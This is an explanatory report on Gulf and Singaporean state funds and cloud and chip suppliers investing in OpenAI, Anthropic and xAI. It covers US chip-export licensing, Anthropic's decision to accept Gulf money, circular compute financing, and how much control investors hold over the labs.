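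In its first year MGX stressed the national interest. Akin Gump's *Ruler of Abu Dhabi Chairs MGX's 2024 Year-End Board Meeting* (2024) describes it as a company meant to speed up the development and adoption of AI in the UAE. At that meeting, Sheikh Tahnoon restated the country's ambition to lead in future technologies. By mid-2026 MGX sounded more like an ordinary fund manager. According to Tolomia's *Abu Dhabi's MGX, backer of Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), it said its first fund would invest across AI, from semiconductors and infrastructure to software platforms.

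MGX closed that fund on 1 July 2026 with $49 billion, $4 billion above its target. The fund drew institutional and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (Nagraj, 2026, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*). Most Gulf sovereign funds mainly invest their own state's capital. Abu Dhabi had never before relied on outsiders' money on this scale (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*).

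Raising money from outside investors gives MGX a reason to put returns first. An investor in Europe gains nothing from a data centre in Abu Dhabi unless the fund owns part of it. Such investors can also decline to invest in the next fund, and MGX will probably need them to reach its goal of managing more than $100 billion. But some of the Gulf investors may be state bodies, which could well care about more than returns.

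MGX invests in computing infrastructure as well as labs. It and partners including BlackRock's infrastructure business bought Aligned Data Centers for roughly $40 billion. It is also planning computing campuses in France with the French lab Mistral and the state investment bank Bpifrance. And it holds stakes in both Anthropic and SpaceX, which leases computing capacity to Anthropic.

MGX's best-documented success so far is Anthropic. MGX put its paper gain at about $20 billion on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX also bought shares in the listing, and that a spokesperson credited the gain partly to buying over several rounds at an attractive average price. Allowing for shares issued since, stock bought in February 2026 had roughly quadrupled in value by the first day of trading, so MGX paid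 about $7 billion if it bought most of its stake in the February round. It paid less if much of the stake is older, and more if it bought heavily in May.

### Qatar and Saudi Arabia

The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) manages about $524 billion. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar’s $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025), Anthropic had previously ignored Middle Eastern sovereign wealth but named QIA as a "significant" investor in September 2025. QIA (2025) attributed its investment to Anthropic's rapid growth and its position with business customers, and mentioned no benefit to Qatar. Much of QIA's statement closely follows the wording of Anthropic's announcement, so it reveals little about how the fund reached its decision.

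QIA invested in Anthropic again in February 2026. Anthropic did not name QIA as an investor in the much larger May round, but it listed only significant investors, so QIA may have bought a smaller amount.

Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN is an operating company as well as an investor. Around the time of President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, it announced that it was buying 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and it made deals with the chip maker AMD and Amazon's cloud business. When HUMAIN bought into xAI, it emphasised the size of its holding more than its purpose. Hancock reports that the Saudi government wants AI to contribute 12% of the country's GDP by the end of the decade. This target makes it plausible that HUMAIN wanted more from xAI than a rising share price, but it covers the whole economy and does not explain any one investment.

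During an earlier technology boom, HUMAIN's backer, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), invested heavily in SoftBank's first Vision Fund, as did Mubadala. The $93 billion fund, launched in 2017, lost money on the office-rental company WeWork and other investments. Both investors can now invest in the labs more directly, PIF through HUMAIN and Mubadala through MGX.

### Singapore

GIC manages Singapore's foreign reserves and says its task is to secure the country's financial future. It holds shares, bonds, property and infrastructure in more than 40 countries. GIC (2026) gave conventional reasons for leading Anthropic's February round. Its executives praised the company's lead among business customers, its technical depth and its management. GIC also described the purchase as "lifecycle" investing, in which it buys into a private company and keeps investing as the company grows. It has bought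 in three successive rounds and intends to stay invested now that Anthropic has listed, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026).

Anthropic (2026) named Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, in February and again in May, but quoted no reason for Temasek's investment either time. Judging only by what it bought, Temasek appears to invest like GIC.

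### Which funds follow a ruler's policy?

All five investors belong to or depend on a state, so it is more useful to compare who runs them and what else those people do than to compare ownership. At MGX, whose founding partners are Mubadala and G42, the overlap with government is extensive. In May 2025 Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, signed an agreement with US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to build a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is developing. The U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward* shows the two countries' presidents watching the signing.

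| Investor | Labs it has backed | Reasons it has given | Ties to its government's AI policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI | AI development in the UAE (2024); investment across AI technology (2026) | Close: the national security adviser chairs it, and its founding partners are building the Abu Dhabi campus |
| HUMAIN | xAI | Little beyond the size of its stake | Close: it is a state-backed AI company and buys advanced chips under US licence |
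| QIA | Anthropic, xAI | Anthropic's growth and business customers | Unclear |
| GIC | Anthropic | Anthropic's lead among businesses; long-term holding | Weak: it manages national reserves |
| Temasek | OpenAI, Anthropic | None in Anthropic's announcements | Apparently weak |

Even MGX has to answer to its outside investors. Its chair is a political figure and its mandate is commercial, but its political and commercial goals will usually align while AI shares are rising. They would conflict if Abu Dhabi wanted MGX to support a lab that had become a bad investment.

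### Returns and industry at home

Financial return is enough to explain most of these purchases. In Anthropic's rounds, the state funds invested alongside venture capital firms and mutual-fund managers, which have no national development goals. If the state funds had wanted something other than profit, they might have paid more than those investors or bought when others wouldn't, but nothing public suggests that they did either.

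There is also strong evidence that Gulf governments want an AI industry at home, though it concerns the governments more than the funds. The UAE aims for AI to contribute 40% of its GDP by 2031. Its main project is the Abu Dhabi campus, which should eventually have 5 gigawatts of capacity, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE, the campus's first gigawatt. The evidence about jobs is weaker, because the published targets measure output and a finished data centre employs few people for its cost.

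MGX does not require every lab it funds to build a data centre in the region, though building one may help the relationship. It invested heavily in Anthropic, which told its staff in 2025 that it would not build data centres there, The American Bazaar reported. MGX has also repeatedly invested in OpenAI, which does have a presence in Abu Dhabi, and the March 2026 round was its fifth follow-on investment in the company.

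### Investment in exchange for chip licences

The US government restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips, so anyone installing them in the Gulf needs a Commerce Department licence. Under President Biden, the UAE's ties to China limited its access, according to *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters report carried by KSL. That changed in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments agreed on a partnership.

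The United States agreed to help the UAE launch a 1-gigawatt data centre as part of the 5-gigawatt campus, subject to American security standards, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*. In return, the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. It also promised to bring its national security rules closer to America's and to prevent anyone from diverting American technology. Sources told Reuters that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

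In effect, the UAE has to pay for a gigawatt in America for every gigawatt it builds at home. This could also bring work to G42, which Middle East AI News' *New US-UAE agreement sure to accelerate G42's US plans* calls the preferred contractor for Emirati data-centre investments abroad. The U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) expected a G42-led consortium to invest in the United States.

The Commerce Department did not issue the first licences to export Nvidia chips to the UAE until autumn 2025, after the UAE had made concrete plans for a matching amount of American investment. *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, cites an American official for this sequence. The licences covered chips worth several billion dollars, but they went to American companies such as Oracle for use in the UAE. G42 received none at that stage, according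 to Digital Watch's *US greenlights Nvidia chip exports to UAE under new AI pact*.

In November 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 and HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips each, or the equivalent, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Both had to meet strict security and reporting requirements. G42's allowance was 7% of the 500,000 chips a year that Reuters' sources had mentioned, but the comparison is loose because American companies operating in the UAE import chips under their own licences.

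The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* reports that the first chips had reached the UAE by May 2026 and more were on the way. The embassy expects the campus's first 500 megawatts, only a tenth of its planned capacity, to come online in 2026. In June, Hancock gave a lower figure of 200 megawatts by the end of the year.

The agreement links chips to American data centres, and the White House's wording did not include shares in AI labs. MGX's purchase of Aligned Data Centers looks more like the investment the UAE promised than its purchase of OpenAI or Anthropic shares does, although the labs spend much of what they raise on computing in the United States. An Emirati official might well present both kinds of purchase to Washington as investment in American AI. It is reasonable to think that Gulf funds buy lab shares to obtain chips, but there is direct evidence only for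 the exchange of data-centre investment for licences.

### Access to models and standing in Washington

Shares are a poor way to secure access to a lab's models. Most customers can pay for access without owning shares, and owning them does not protect a country from an American ban. In June 2026, Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them (Fortune, 2026). Abu Dhabi's MGX and Singapore's GIC and Temasek had bought Anthropic shares about two weeks earlier, but those shares could not give either country access to the models while they were offline.

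Gulf governments treat AI investment as part of their relationship with Washington. The Commerce Department approved the chips for G42 and HUMAIN during the Saudi crown prince's visit to Washington, according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*. The National's *US approves export of Nvidia AI chips to UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2025) reports that the UAE's ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, welcomed the decision as a milestone in an enduring partnership. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that a year later, as Anthropic's shares started trading, an Emirati delegation was seeking closer ties with American companies. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the Gulf's money helps the United States build AI infrastructure faster, which gives the Gulf states bargaining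 power.

In Anthropic's case, MGX seems to have cared more about the expected return than about pleasing the Trump administration. The federal government blacklisted the company in March 2026 over national security concerns, but MGX bought more of its shares in May and again in November.

### How Anthropic came to accept Gulf money

Anthropic first faced the question of sovereign investment in a sale it did not control. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX bought 8% of the company for $500 million in 2021 and later went bankrupt. In early 2024, its administrators sold the shares to repay customers. Sovereign funds were interested, but Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia on national security grounds, according to PYMNTS's *FTX’s Stake in Anthropic Draws Sovereign Wealth Fund Investors*, citing CNBC. Anthropic founders Dario and Daniela Amodei took no part in the talks but had the right to challenge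 buyers.

An investment firm from the UAE bought some of FTX's shares in Anthropic. Semafor later wrote that Anthropic had initially ruled out all money from the Gulf, on moral as well as security grounds. Both can be true if Anthropic objected to taking new money from Gulf states but tolerated an Emirati buyer in another shareholder's sale. The proceeds went to FTX's creditors, so Anthropic did not come to depend on the buyer for funding.

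In a message to staff that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why the company had changed course and would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He estimated that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and wrote that staying at the frontier would be "substantially harder" without it. He accepted that the decision would enrich dictators but thought it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*.

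This was in tension with Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world, partly so that authoritarian governments could not overpower them. He tried to resolve the tension by separating money from control. The investments would be "purely financial", and Anthropic would not build data centres in the region. It would sell its services there, which he considered clearly good, and would enforce its usual rules on how customers use them.

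He also described how the separation might fail. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, quotes him as worrying that investors could gain "some soft power" because Anthropic would hope for their money in later rounds. He suspected that the largest investments might be hard to get without agreeing to other things. He also saw a "race to the bottom", in which labs gained an advantage by drawing closer to Gulf governments. He wrote that he would have preferred all the labs to refuse together, but they had not, and Anthropic couldn't bring that about alone.

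QIA invested less than two months after the leak, and MGX took part in both 2026 rounds. None of Anthropic's three funding announcements between September 2025 and May 2026 named a Saudi fund. The announcements list only larger investors, so a Saudi fund could have bought a small stake. Still, Anthropic appears to have kept its original objection to Saudi money while dropping its wider objection.

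### The security objections and the replies

Critics worry first that a state that has invested billions of dollars in a lab might use that leverage to ask it to open a data centre, relax its rules for a government customer or stay quiet about abuses. Defenders of the investments reply that the funds own a few per cent at most and have no control. This reply addresses formal power but not Amodei's worry about future funding rounds, where a fund's leverage depends on how badly the lab needs that particular fund.

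By 2026 Anthropic had many other investors to turn to. Besides Microsoft and Nvidia, it named 37 firms as leaders, co-leaders or significant investors in the February round. If the estimate above is about right, MGX's roughly $7 billion was about 7% of the $95 billion Anthropic raised in February and May combined. Anthropic would not have wanted to lose that money, but MGX could hardly have used it to dictate terms. A lab struggling to raise money would be in a much weaker position.

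The United States also screens foreign investors through the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury. CFIUS can review deals that give a foreigner control of an American business. Since the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act of 2018, it can also review some smaller stakes in companies that deal with critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. These are stakes that give the investor a board or board observer seat, access to nonpublic technical information or a role in important decisions. CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal, and the president can block it.

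A fund that buys a small stake and gets none of these things normally falls outside CFIUS review. CFIUS is therefore a good safeguard against a fund that seeks a lab's technical secrets or a vote on its board. It does little about informal influence, because a lab that hopes for more money may do an investor favours without granting it any right that the committee could examine. CFIUS also keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders seldom know whether it has looked at a particular stake.

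The worry about technology reaching China applies more to chips than to shares. A financial investor does not receive a lab's models or training methods, but a data centre in Abu Dhabi contains thousands of restricted chips that someone could misuse or divert. This is why the licences carry security conditions, and probably why American operators received theirs before G42 did. The National (2025) reported that some American commentators still wanted to slow the partnership in the summer of 2025. Al Otaiba answered that the UAE was a trusted partner helping American technology spread. The strength of his argument depends on how well the Commerce Department enforces its conditions, and the UAE had received only its first batch of chips by the following spring.

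Small stakes and government reviews do not answer the objection that the labs are enriching authoritarian governments. Amodei conceded in 2025 that this would happen. The $20 billion gain that MGX reported in November 2026 shows how large the benefit can be, even if some of it belongs to outside investors.

Amodei's main defence was that Anthropic's rivals were already taking the money. OpenAI had Emirati backing for its $500 billion American data-centre project in January 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, travelled with Trump to the Gulf that May, as did Elon Musk of xAI. This fairly explains why refusing alone would have put Anthropic at a disadvantage. But accepting the money did not keep it from rivals, because MGX went on to invest in all three labs. Anthropic also needed the money less than Amodei had feared. So many other investors wanted its shares in 2026 that it could probably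 have replaced MGX that year, and MGX would have missed most of its gain.

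## What changes when the investor also sells the lab its computing?

A state fund that buys shares in a lab earns nothing until the shares rise. Supplier-investors such as Amazon and Nvidia also earn money by selling the lab computing. Commentators call the arrangement circular financing when an investor's money comes back to it as sales. Such financing can make demand for computing look stronger than it is, and can leave a lab dependent on companies that sell competing models.

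### Amazon and Anthropic, step by step

In April 2026 Amazon bought $5 billion of non-voting preferred shares in Anthropic. The same month, Anthropic signed its ten-year take-or-pay contract for at least $110 billion of Amazon's chips and cloud services. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), Anthropic can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. Amazon invested another $5 billion in May, as part of Anthropic's $65 billion round.

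As Anthropic uses the computing, its payments become revenue for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The minimum averages $11 billion a year. That is about 6% of AWS's sales, which were running at $184 billion a year in the third quarter, according to Amazon (2026).

The investor's stake then rises in value. Investors in the May round valued Anthropic at $900 billion before their new money, up from $380 billion in February. If Amazon paid February's price for its April shares, its $5 billion investment was worth nearly $12 billion within weeks. A large computing contract helps justify such a valuation because investors are paying for growth that Anthropic could not deliver without the capacity.

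### How much of the money is Amazon's own?

The $10 billion Amazon invested in the spring covers only 9% of the contract's $110 billion bill. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon has promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. The full $25 billion would cover 23% of the bill, leaving $85 billion to come from Anthropic's customers or other investors.

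The first year looks very different because Amazon invested $10 billion in Anthropic just as their computing contract, averaging $11 billion a year, began. Someone looking only at that year could conclude that Amazon was funding nearly all of its own sales to Anthropic.

Nobody can trace individual dollars through Anthropic's accounts, so a better test is to compare what customers pay Anthropic with what it spends on computing from all suppliers. Zinner reports that in the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure, so investors must have paid for at least half of that. A year later, these costs were 55% of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was $17.0 billion and computing cost $9.9 billion, so customers covered all of the computing costs with about $7 billion left over. Other costs exceeded that remainder, leaving an operating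 loss of $567 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

Anthropic's savings support the same conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that by the autumn it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. So it had used a net total of only about $10 billion of its investors' money, and most of the rest had not yet gone to suppliers.

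Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing and also buy Claude for their own use or products. While a bank using Claude through AWS is a customer that doesn't supply Anthropic, Amazon pays for some of the computing it sells to Anthropic when it buys Claude for its own staff.

The computing bill is also about to grow, with $70.7 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's other costs were running at about $23 billion a year, excluding a $2 billion non-cash charge. If its revenue stayed at the third quarter's pace of $67.8 billion a year, it would have about $45 billion left for computing. The other $26 billion, more than a third of the bill, would have to come from money investors had given it. To cover everything from sales, Anthropic's revenue over the year would have to average about 38% more than the third quarter's pace. Revenue rose 47% between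 the second and third quarters, so Anthropic may well manage this. But if growth slowed sharply, investors would again be paying for much of its computing.

### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Anthropic's October prospectus left the total of its commitments blank, so readers added up the contracts and reached different totals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $542 billion to $567 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, included chip-leasing deals and reached as much as $750 billion. Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion.

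Anthropic put its total compute commitments at $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised the figure to $900.9 billion eight days later. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of this by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The 2 November total excluded another $125 billion to $150 billion that Anthropic expects to pay for Google-designed chips (TPUs) between 2028 and 2031, which would bring the total to more than $1 trillion.

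Anthropic's minimum payments to the three cloud companies that own shares in it come to $276.2 billion by Sean's count, less than a third of the total. Microsoft's minimum of $44.9 billion is much smaller than Google's or Amazon's. Some of the other contracts are easier to leave. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI division, but either company can cancel from early 2027 with 90 days' notice. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) classifies $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable.

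### The other deals

Google's deal with Anthropic resembles Amazon's but has different conditions. Under an agreement signed in March 2026, Google bought $10 billion of preferred shares and offered to buy up to $20 billion more until December 2030. To draw on that money, Anthropic has to meet revenue targets and conditions in some of its computing contracts with other companies. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contract (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*), but it says it has exceeded them in the past. The offer shrinks by up to $10 billion if Google buys shares at Anthropic's listing. Google bought $10 billion then, so about $10 billion probably remains.

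Amazon's conditions make its deal more circular than Google's. Amazon provides more money as Anthropic takes on more computing capacity. Google can hold some of its money back unless Anthropic's sales grow, so customers have to spend more first.

Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic in November 2025, when Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Nvidia promised to invest up to $10 billion at the same time, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitment to Microsoft has since risen to $44.9 billion, running from November 2026 to June 2033. Anthropic can cancel any part of the capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

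OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so less is known about its contracts. In its October 2025 restructuring, it committed to buy $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft had by then committed about $13 billion to OpenAI. Even if OpenAI spent all of that money on Azure, it would cover only about 5% of the contract.

Amazon's investment in OpenAI could pay for much more of what the lab buys from Amazon. AIStockWire puts Amazon's contracts with the two labs at $248 billion, which leaves $138 billion for OpenAI after subtracting Anthropic's minimum. That matches the $38 billion, seven-year contract OpenAI signed in November 2025 plus the $100 billion over eight years it added in February 2026, when Amazon agreed to invest. OpenAI's bill therefore averages about $18 billion a year. Amazon paid OpenAI $50 billion between March and July, enough to cover nearly three years of that bill.

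Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI is harder to compare with its sales, because Nvidia sells most of its chips to data centre companies. OpenAI might pay Oracle for computing, and Oracle might spend some of that money on Nvidia chips. Under the abandoned $100 billion plan, Nvidia would have invested in stages as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of Nvidia equipment, much like Amazon's milestones for Anthropic. The $30 billion deal replaced that plan with cash, and OpenAI said it would use about 5 gigawatts of computing on Nvidia's next generation of systems.

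| Investor and lab | Cash paid | Still conditional | What the lab has agreed to buy | Cash as a share of purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | $18 billion | Up to $15 billion, on capacity milestones | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 | 16% |
| Google and Anthropic | $33 billion | Probably about $10 billion, on revenue targets and other conditions | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 | 27% |
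| Microsoft and Anthropic | Up to $5 billion committed, plus shares bought at the listing | Not stated | At least $44.9 billion by June 2033 | About 11%, without the listing shares |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About $13 billion committed by October 2025 | Not stated | $250 billion | 5% |
| Amazon and OpenAI | $50 billion | Nothing | About $138 billion | 36% |
| Nvidia and OpenAI | $30 billion | Nothing | About 5 gigawatts of computing | Cannot be calculated |

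The last column shows the largest share that an investor's past payments could cover. The true share is lower because the labs spent some of the older money before these contracts began, and they also use investors' money for salaries and other suppliers.

### Profits from the shares and from the sales

Amazon's $16.8 billion gain on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026 included $12.3 billion from revaluing its holdings after the February round, Nolan reports. Such gains are irregular. In the third quarter, AWS's operating profit rose 55% from a year earlier, but Amazon's net income fell 2.4%. Amazon attributed the fall mainly to a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic that had raised its net income in the same quarter of 2025, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

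Alphabet, Google's parent company, had an even bigger swing. It gained $99.03 billion in the second quarter on stakes in companies including SpaceX and Anthropic, then lost $8.66 billion on its shareholdings in the third, according to 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026). Google's cloud business made an operating profit of $11.12 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). At that rate, it would need nine quarters to match Alphabet's second-quarter paper gain. It is unclear how much of that gain came from Anthropic, because Alphabet does not name the company in its 2026 filings.

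Amazon valued its Anthropic stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Convertible notes made up $146.2 billion of this, but Anthropic valued those notes at $130.5 billion on the same date. The $15.7 billion difference shows how uncertain these values were before the shares began trading.

Amazon has far more to gain from Anthropic's shares than from selling it computing. AWS keeps about 39% of its sales as operating profit. At that margin, it would make about $43 billion over ten years on Anthropic's $110 billion minimum. Amazon's paper gain on the stake was already about $220 billion, or $205 billion using Anthropic's value for the notes. AWS may well earn less on a contract this large, which would widen the difference. Amazon therefore has good reason to keep Anthropic growing even if it earns little on the computing, and to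 avoid charging slightly more if that would reduce the value of the shares.

But paper gains do not give Amazon cash to build data centres. In the year to September 2026, it spent $42.4 billion more cash than it brought in, mainly because of its investment in AI infrastructure.

### Do these deals inflate demand?

Critics have good reason to worry about the contracts that run into the 2030s. At the end of September, AWS had a backlog of about $578 billion in purchases that customers had promised to make. Contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI could account for up to 43% of it, and Amazon owns shares in both. If demand for AI fell, Amazon's two biggest AI customers could buy less from it at the same time as its stakes in them lost much of their value.

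The labs' customers have promised to spend much less than the labs have. Kahn reports that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026, Anthropic's signed customer contracts were due to bring in about $10.8 billion in future revenue, just over 1% of the $900.9 billion it has promised to spend. Anthropic is offering discounts to get more customers to sign fixed, multi-year contracts.

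Defenders reply that these deals give scarce computing to companies that need it but could not otherwise afford to reserve it. The evidence of scarcity is strong. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* describes a scramble for computing after unexpected demand for Anthropic's coding and office products. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing at short notice, which it said "costs significantly more" than similar computing under its long contracts. A company with a lot of unused capacity would have no reason to pay that premium.

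Amazon was short of capacity too. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in the summer that even $220 billion of capital spending would not meet all of the year's demand (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). Some of that demand came from labs spending investors' money on training, so Amazon's shortage is weaker evidence than Anthropic's growing sales.

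The argument that the labs lack cash fits Anthropic's early years better than its recent deals. In 2025 its computing bill was far larger than its revenue, and it could not have grown as fast without outside money. By September 2026 it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, and still had financing available from Google and Amazon. By then the deals seem to have been more useful for securing capacity and spreading risk than for covering immediate costs. The argument fits OpenAI better because OpenAI still depends heavily on new investment.

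Scarcity in 2026 also does not prove that customers will want all this computing in 2033. Amodei says Anthropic plans for growth near the tenth percentile of what it expects, so that it could still pay if sales fell short. That is cautious if its forecasts are sound, but a company whose revenue grew about twelvefold in a year has little experience to base forecasts on.

### What competition authorities found

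In January 2025, US Federal Trade Commission staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received a share of the labs' revenue or profits, along with various rights to be consulted, to exercise some control, or to limit the labs' dealings with others. The labs had to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. The partners also shared technical and business information that other companies could not get.

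The FTC's staff warned that these terms could make it harder for a lab to change suppliers and for other AI developers to find computing and engineers. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chair a few days later, dissented from part of the report.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority also examined the three partnerships and decided, between September 2024 and March 2025, that none qualified for investigation under its merger rules. It concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it. The suppliers have since invested much more. In 2026, Amazon bought $50 billion of OpenAI shares and Google invested at least $20 billion in Anthropic.

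### Are the labs tied to one supplier?

The FTC's concern about switching fit OpenAI well in its early years, when Microsoft was its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft gave up exclusivity in January 2025 but kept the right to match rival offers for new capacity. It gave up that right in October, when OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services as part of the same agreement. OpenAI seems to have gained the freedom to use other suppliers partly by promising to buy more from Microsoft.

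By AIStockWire's count, Oracle has about 41% of the value of OpenAI's computing contracts, Microsoft 34% and Amazon 19%. Oracle is not one of OpenAI's main shareholders, so a company does not need a large stake to win the lab's business.

Anthropic buys from even more suppliers. It runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. It has built software that assigns work to these chips, which the company says took "years of significant investment", Forlini reports. It also rents computing from SpaceX, which owns the rival lab xAI. Its largest minimum commitment, to Google, is only about 13% of its total.

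These purchases are strong evidence against the claim that an investor can keep a large lab to itself. They are weaker evidence about smaller labs, which may not be able to afford the engineering needed to run their models on several kinds of chip. Even Anthropic still has a main supplier. It called AWS its primary cloud provider and training partner in a May 2026 funding announcement that GIC also published.

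Using several suppliers also does not make it easier to buy less. Anthropic could send additional work to Google if Amazon's service got worse, but it would still owe Amazon the minimum until 2036. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" over Anthropic's, and that they could use what they learn about its business to compete with it. Buying from all three reduces the first risk, since they are unlikely to cut it off together, but increases the second, because more competitors can see what Anthropic needs.

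Anthropic hopes to depend less on the big cloud companies through a programme called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases computing from partners that find the sites and run the data centres. The rent comes to $125.2 billion over five-year leases. But Anthropic can also borrow from a supplier outside the big clouds. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPUs and leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent. Anthropic cannot take the money as cash or use it to pay anyone else. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years.

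## What can investors make a lab do?

Broadcom's rights over Anthropic come from a contract, while shareholders' rights usually come from their votes, which they use to elect the directors. A large investor may also negotiate its own board seat, or a veto over selling the company or issuing new shares. An investor keeps this formal control for as long as it owns the shares.

An investor that has not yet paid also has bargaining power, even without votes. It can refuse to invest again, or make a tranche of funding conditional on the lab doing something first. It loses most of this power once it has paid, unless the lab expects to ask it for more money.

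Outside investors have very little formal control over OpenAI and Anthropic. They differ more in how much money they have made conditional:

| Investor and lab | Formal control | Money made conditional |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank and OpenAI | Cannot appoint directors | $20 billion in 2025, on a restructuring; since paid |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Cannot appoint directors | $35 billion in 2026, reportedly on a listing or a technological milestone; since paid |
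| Microsoft and OpenAI | Cannot appoint directors | None known |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Non-voting shares | Up to $15 billion, on computing capacity |
| Google and Anthropic | Non-voting shares | $10 billion, on revenue targets and other conditions |
| AMD and Anthropic | Non-voting shares | Up to $2.5 billion, on delivery and use of AMD's chips |
| State funds and Anthropic | Probably ordinary votes, too few to decide anything | None known |

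A state fund that asked for a board seat would also risk a US government review of its investment. Investors in xAI have even less influence, since they now own small stakes in SpaceX, which Musk controls.

Anthropic's listing reduced its suppliers' bargaining power. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of shares in stages, as Anthropic received AMD's chips and began using them, and Google had offered $20 billion on conditions. At the listing, AMD paid $2.5 billion and Google paid $10 billion. Zinner explains that Anthropic got this $12.5 billion without having to meet the conditions. Zinner also cautions that suppliers' contractual rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

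### SoftBank's condition

SoftBank's 2025 commitment to OpenAI is the clearest public case of an investor attaching a condition to its money. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the commitment was for up to $40 billion, valuing OpenAI at $260 billion before the new money. The first $10 billion was due in April 2025 and did not depend on any restructuring. The second payment, planned for December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026, and $10 billion if it did not.

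A waterfall is the set of rules for which investors receive a company's profits, in what order and up to what amount. Under OpenAI's old structure, SoftBank bought rights that would turn into preferred shares only after the restructuring.

Missing the restructuring deadline would have cost OpenAI $20 billion, half of the round. Other investors had supplied a quarter of the April payment, so SoftBank's own investment would have fallen from $30 billion to about $17.5 billion. OpenAI completed the restructuring in late October, two months before the deadline, and SoftBank paid in full.

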